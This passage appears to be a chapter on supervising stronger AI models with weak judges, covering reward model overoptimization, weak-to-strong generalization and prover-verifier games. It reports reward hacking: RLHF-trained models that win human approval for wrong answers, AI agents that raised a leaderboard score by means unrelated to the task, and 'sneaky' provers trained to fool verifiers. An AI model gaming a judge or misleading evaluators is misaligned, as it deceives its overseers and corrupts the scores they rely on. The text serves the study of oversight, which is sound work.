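Mistakes that all the participants share are harder to deal with, because they require no dishonesty. Suppose most of the models miscount April to December as eight months and answer that Ana has 6 days left. The predictor gives that answer a probability of 0.20 without seeing another response, 0.60 after seeing one with the same mistake, and 0.10 after seeing the correct calculation, so the mistaken model scores 1.10 and the correct one scores −0.69.

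A correct model could still outscore the others if its answer helped the predictor recognize their errors, but a very small predictor is unlikely to do so. The theory doesn't rule out this failure, because it defines an honest answer as one that reports what the model believes, whether or not the belief is true. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as models improve, which suggests that shared errors will become more of a problem. Shared errors may also help explain the poor results on general knowledge, since models trained on similar text could have learned the same false facts.

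Choosing the predictor is a more immediate difficulty. With the same participants, one predictor favoured the honest copy 80% of the time and another only 44%. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. The evaluator therefore still needs some labels, and a predictor chosen on questions people can check may not work on those they can't.

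## Training a stronger model on a weak judge's verdicts

Unlike scoring alone, training changes the model towards whatever the judge rewards, so mistaken verdicts that are rare at first can become common. This is true whether the reward comes from a person, a reward model or a method such as peer prediction.

In an invented example, 60% of a model's answers are correct, 38% are plainly wrong, and 2% contain a subtle mistake that the judge never notices. The judge accepts 70% of the correct answers, 10% of the plainly wrong ones and all of those with the subtle mistake. It works well as a filter, since 88% of the answers it accepts are correct.

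Suppose a developer repeatedly trains the model on the accepted answers and draws new answers from it for the judge to evaluate. If the model learns to reproduce the mix of answers it trains on, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the judge's acceptance rate for that kind, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Subtly wrong answers | Answers the judge accepts |
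|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 2% | 48% |
| 2 | 93% | 6% | 71% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | 75% |
| 10 | 46% | 54% | 86% |

The first two rounds help because they remove plainly wrong answers. After that, the subtle mistake spreads because the judge accepts it more often than it accepts a correct answer. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think training was going well.

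### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, which chose the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those choices. They then used each proxy to improve a language model's responses and scored the results with the gold model.

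The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. They describe it with the KL divergence between the improved model and the original, which measures how far the model has moved. For best-of-N, this distance depends only on the number of samples:

$$\text{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score $R$ followed these two curves:

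$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement in the gold score, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The gold score peaks where the curve's slope is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning (RL).

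For best-of-N with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples. It already reaches 0.99 with 16 samples, so stopping well before the peak still gives most of the benefit. By 60,000 samples, the score has fallen to 1.16.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Distances from the original model aren't comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moved the model much farther for the same improvement.

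Random error in the proxy would not explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that the proxy scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average. The real improvement is half what the proxy's score indicates, but pushing that score higher never makes the responses worse. Since the gold score did fall, the proxies' errors must have been more harmful than random noise, as in the invented example, where the answers the judge rates highest are wrong.

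Larger proxies and more training data both helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a difference, but repeating the same ones four times did not. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, worked no better than stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

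Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger language model exploits a weak proxy more, using a proxy of 12 million parameters and language models of 1.2 and 6 billion. The larger model improved less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score was nearly the same. This is encouraging for weak judges, but it compares only two sizes of GPT-3. In Zhou and colleagues' later experiment, judges accepted far more of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak one's.

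Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

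A newer study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It relates quality to the number of comparisons $M$ and the allowed KL divergence $K$. Up to a constant factor, quality grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once $K$ is large enough, only more data helps, and it helps very slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles $\log M$ but raises the limit on quality by only about 41%.

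### Approval and correctness after training

In these experiments, one model stands in for the people whose preferences matter. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied human evaluators directly. The researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, and had people evaluate its answers from before and after the training. The tasks were the QuALITY reading questions and a set of programming problems called APPS. Software can check the answers to both.

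Human approval rose more than correctness did, and people accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than before training. The researchers calculated that share only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Otherwise, the share could have risen because the trained model's wrong answers came from harder questions, where people make more mistakes anyway.

A developer who measured progress by approval would therefore have overestimated it. If approval rises by ten points and correctness by two, then in the simplest case the other eight points are new mistakes by the evaluators.

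### Weak-to-strong generalization

Weak supervision may work because of what the strong model already knows. A model that can write complicated software presumably has some idea of what working software looks like, so the supervisor may only have to point it towards the right task. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the reverse of distillation.

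They first trained a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels, and had it label new examples. Next they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which they call the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

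$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 72%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0. The measure becomes unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor had scored 78%, a one-point change in the student's score would change the PGR by 0.5.

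Students almost always beat their supervisors. How much of the gap they recovered depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's own confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and above 40% for some small gaps | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
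| Choosing the better chatbot response | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Further training on unrated conversations |

Confident answers can be rewarded by adding a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confident predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and GPT-4 as the student, this raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students and worsened results on some datasets, such as those on which larger models do badly even with correct labels.

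### When the student copies mistakes

Whether a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes should depend partly on whether those mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose Ana's company has a small model mark replies about leave as right or wrong, and 20% of its marks are wrong for no consistent reason. A student that learns to recognise a correct leave calculation will match the 80% of marks that are accurate. It would have to memorise individual examples to match the inaccurate ones.

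Now suppose all the wrong marks occur because the small model accepts any reply that ignores the employee's start date. The student can match every mark by learning to do the same. The training data give it no reason to prefer the correct rule, although its earlier training may.

Burns and colleagues found that their students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student that had learned the task perfectly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but the students agreed noticeably more often than that. Stopping the training earlier gave better students, but the researchers needed correct labels to know when to stop. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, even though a larger model can more easily memorise arbitrary labels.

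"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also reports evidence that training on weak labels can make the correct answer easier to read from a model's internal activity. A simple classifier trained to do this was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% of the time after the model had trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy.

*Weak-to-strong Generalization via Formative Learning from Student Demonstrations & Teacher Evaluation* attributes the copying to the training objective, which pulls the student towards the weak model's behaviour. The paper proposes a method in which the student writes its own answers, the weak model evaluates them, and the objective keeps the student close to its own earlier behaviour. This worked better than existing weak-to-strong methods in the paper's experiments.

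### The weak result on reward modelling

Choosing between chatbot responses is the most important of the three tasks, because it is what a reward model does. Burns and colleagues suggest that preferences between responses may not stand out in a base model the way grammar or sentiment does. Training the student on the conversations first, without ratings, improved the PGR by roughly 10–20%. Training through models of intermediate size, which had worked for chess, made no difference here.

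They conclude that ordinary RLHF may work poorly on models much more capable than people. Their experiment probably understates the difficulty, because they measured only the reward model's accuracy and never trained another model on its scores. Gao and colleagues' results show that a reward model can be accurate on ordinary responses and still give high scores to bad ones once a model has been trained to maximize those scores.

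### How well the experiment stands in for people

Burns and colleagues raise objections to their own analogy. Their strong models had learned to predict human text, not the output of small models, so a small model's mistakes were probably hard for them to imitate. Future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a model trained on human labels might learn to give the answer a person would give, mistakes included.

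The other objection is that the strong model's original training text probably included questions much like the test questions, with good answers. A model more capable than any person might have skills that nobody has written about, and a few labels might not bring those out. Burns and colleagues partly tested this with image models, using a weak supervisor to train a model that had learned from unlabeled images. The PGR was still about 40–60%.

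Calculating the PGR requires correct labels, so a developer who has only weak supervision can't tell whether the training worked. Burns and colleagues used correct labels while developing their methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

*EnsemW2S* (2025) repeated the basic experiment with open models and science exam questions. It also strengthened the supervisor by combining several weak models, each trained to focus on the mistakes of the ones before it. This raised the PGR for many pairs of models, and one GPT-2 student even beat its ceiling. But in tests where the student had to learn harder questions than the supervisor had trained on, a more accurate supervisor didn't always produce a better student. For example, the largest students didn't improve when their GPT-2 supervisor did.

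*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, a task close to the one where Burns and colleagues had recovered about 10% of the gap. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after five days of inventing and testing methods, at a cost of about $18,000.

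One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, treats each weak label as possibly wrong. It first checks which response the untrained student already prefers, then uses clues such as the supervisor's confidence to estimate how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example. From these it calculates the probability that each label is correct, trains the student on the corrected labels, and uses the trained student to correct them again. The method works only if the student's preferences carry some information.

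That condition seems not to have held in practice. When Wen and colleagues tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They blame the base model's weak preferences and think a better way of eliciting them might help.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, gives results for the two best methods on new tasks. The best method recovered 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the code results worse.

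The 0.97 needs some caution because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked to a server that compared them with the correct labels and returned a PGR. They were therefore optimising a score, with the risks that Gao and colleagues describe. Some found ways to raise it that had nothing to do with weak supervision, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. The good result on mathematics suggests that much of the improvement was real, but the search relied on correct labels at every step, and these would be missing in the situation the experiment is supposed to represent.

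Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with very few examples, noisy rewards, or rewards computed without the correct answers. Some models improved on new problems as their training reward rose. Others quickly reached the maximum reward but had only memorised the training problems. Llama-3.2-3B failed under all three conditions until the researchers first trained it on more text from the subject and on written-out reasoning. The result depended on what the student could already do, as in the production test on Sonnet 4.

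### Preference labels from a small model

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, report that labels from OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, can replace human labels. They used about 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses that crowd workers had compared. OPT-125M learned from the workers' choices on part of the data and then labelled the rest. The researchers used DPO to train larger models on these labels, and trained other copies on the workers' labels for the same pairs. A separate reward model scored the results.

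| Student | Labels from OPT-125M | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Gemma-7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |

When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, the two kinds of training performed about equally well. This comparison is probably fairer than the scores in the table, which come from a reward model that may share the small labeller's biases.

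Using a larger model as the labeller did little to improve the student's score. With OPT-1.3B as the student, the score was 4.84 with labels from OPT-125M, 4.91 with labels from Llama-3-8B and 4.52 with labels from GPT-4. But GPT-4 was only prompted, while the other two were trained on the crowd workers' choices. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for the value of examples from the same dataset than for the ability of small models.

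The small model's labels reproduced human judgments with some of the noise removed. Crowd workers are inconsistent, and a small model that learns their general preferences won't copy every careless choice. Where OPT-125M disagreed with a worker, its choice was the better one nearly half the time. Such labels are useful to anyone who can afford to label only part of a dataset. They offer little help with tasks that people can't judge, because the small model would have no reliable judgments to learn from.

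Tao and Li's result also doesn't contradict the poor result on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately a student could predict human preferences, while Tao and Li measured the quality of the responses after training. A labeller that is often wrong when two responses are close in quality can still improve a model's responses overall.

### Training on a critic's comments

A weak model may be able to comment usefully on an answer without being able to tell whether the answer is right. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) use such comments for training, giving them to the model that wrote the answer rather than to a judge.

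The first experiment involved no training. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, answered a question, a 3.8-billion-parameter model commented on the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

Much of the gain on IFEval may have come from the chance to revise. Jin and colleagues also had Phi-4 revise its answers using a comment that, where possible, had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. Accuracy was still 68.3%, well above the score without revision. They didn't test revision without a comment, which had slightly improved answers in Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

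The training method works in four steps:

1. The strong model answers a question, and the weak critic comments on the answer.
2. The strong model revises its answer using the comment.
3. The software keeps the comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful.
4. The strong model trains to give each token of its original answer the probability it would have given with the comment in the prompt.

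The last step is context distillation, which trains the model to answer without the comment the way it would if it could see the comment. The process then repeats with new answers and comments.

On IFEval, a test of instruction following, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, a different model with 4 billion parameters rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds of training but fell back to 39.3% after ten. The gain at six rounds is about five more correct answers, and the researchers selected that round by its score on the same questions. So far, only the instruction-following result is convincing.

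The third step also limits what the method can show about weak supervision. The software needs the ground truth to check whether a revised answer is correct, so the critic isn't the only source of supervision. A developer with correct answers could train the model on them directly, and Jin and colleagues report no scores for that alternative. The method would be much more useful for oversight if it worked without this check.

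### Solutions that a small model can check

A developer can train the strong model to write answers that a weak judge can check, instead of improving the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school-level math problems. The strong model, or prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller verifier scored them. Both models came from the GPT-4 family.

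The researchers wanted the prover and verifier to have two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even when the prover is trying to get one accepted. Neither property holds perfectly for language models, so the researchers aimed for the verifier to accept most correct solutions and few wrong ones.

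Training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using the answer key. The prover then trains in two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. It earns a reward when the verifier scores its solution highly, provided the solution is correct in the helpful role or wrong in the "sneaky" role. The wrong solutions from the sneaky role go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the verifier learns to reject mistakes it used to miss.

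The exact reward explains part of the method's cost. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem. In the helpful role, the reward is

$$\begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is correct} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution is wrong} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A correct solution therefore loses a point if the verifier rates it less convincing than average. This penalty discourages the prover from using methods that reach the right answer but that the verifier can't follow.

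Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that puts correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness.

Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, which the researchers tested by training new provers solely to defeat them. These provers could defeat a verifier with a thousandth of their training computation until the fourth round. After the first round, they could not defeat one with a hundredth in any round the researchers tried. This directly addresses the problem in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the proxy never learned from the responses that fooled it.

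Training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to it. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

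People then had 45 seconds to check each solution. When the researchers trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less heavily trained solutions. People checking the helpful prover's solutions became faster and more accurate over the rounds, and by the end they judged them as accurately as the original model's solutions.

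The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on whether anyone will check the solutions, since a user who accepts every answer without reading it would be better off with the more accurate model.

The experiment covered one dataset, and both models needed correct labels throughout. The human judges were weak only because they had so little time; most adults could check school-level math with a few more minutes. It is harder to say whether a clearer solution would help someone who doesn't understand the subject.

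Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss of accuracy by letting the model reason in whatever way works best, then having it write a separate solution for the judge. The judge could check that solution but couldn't tell from it how the model had reached its answer.
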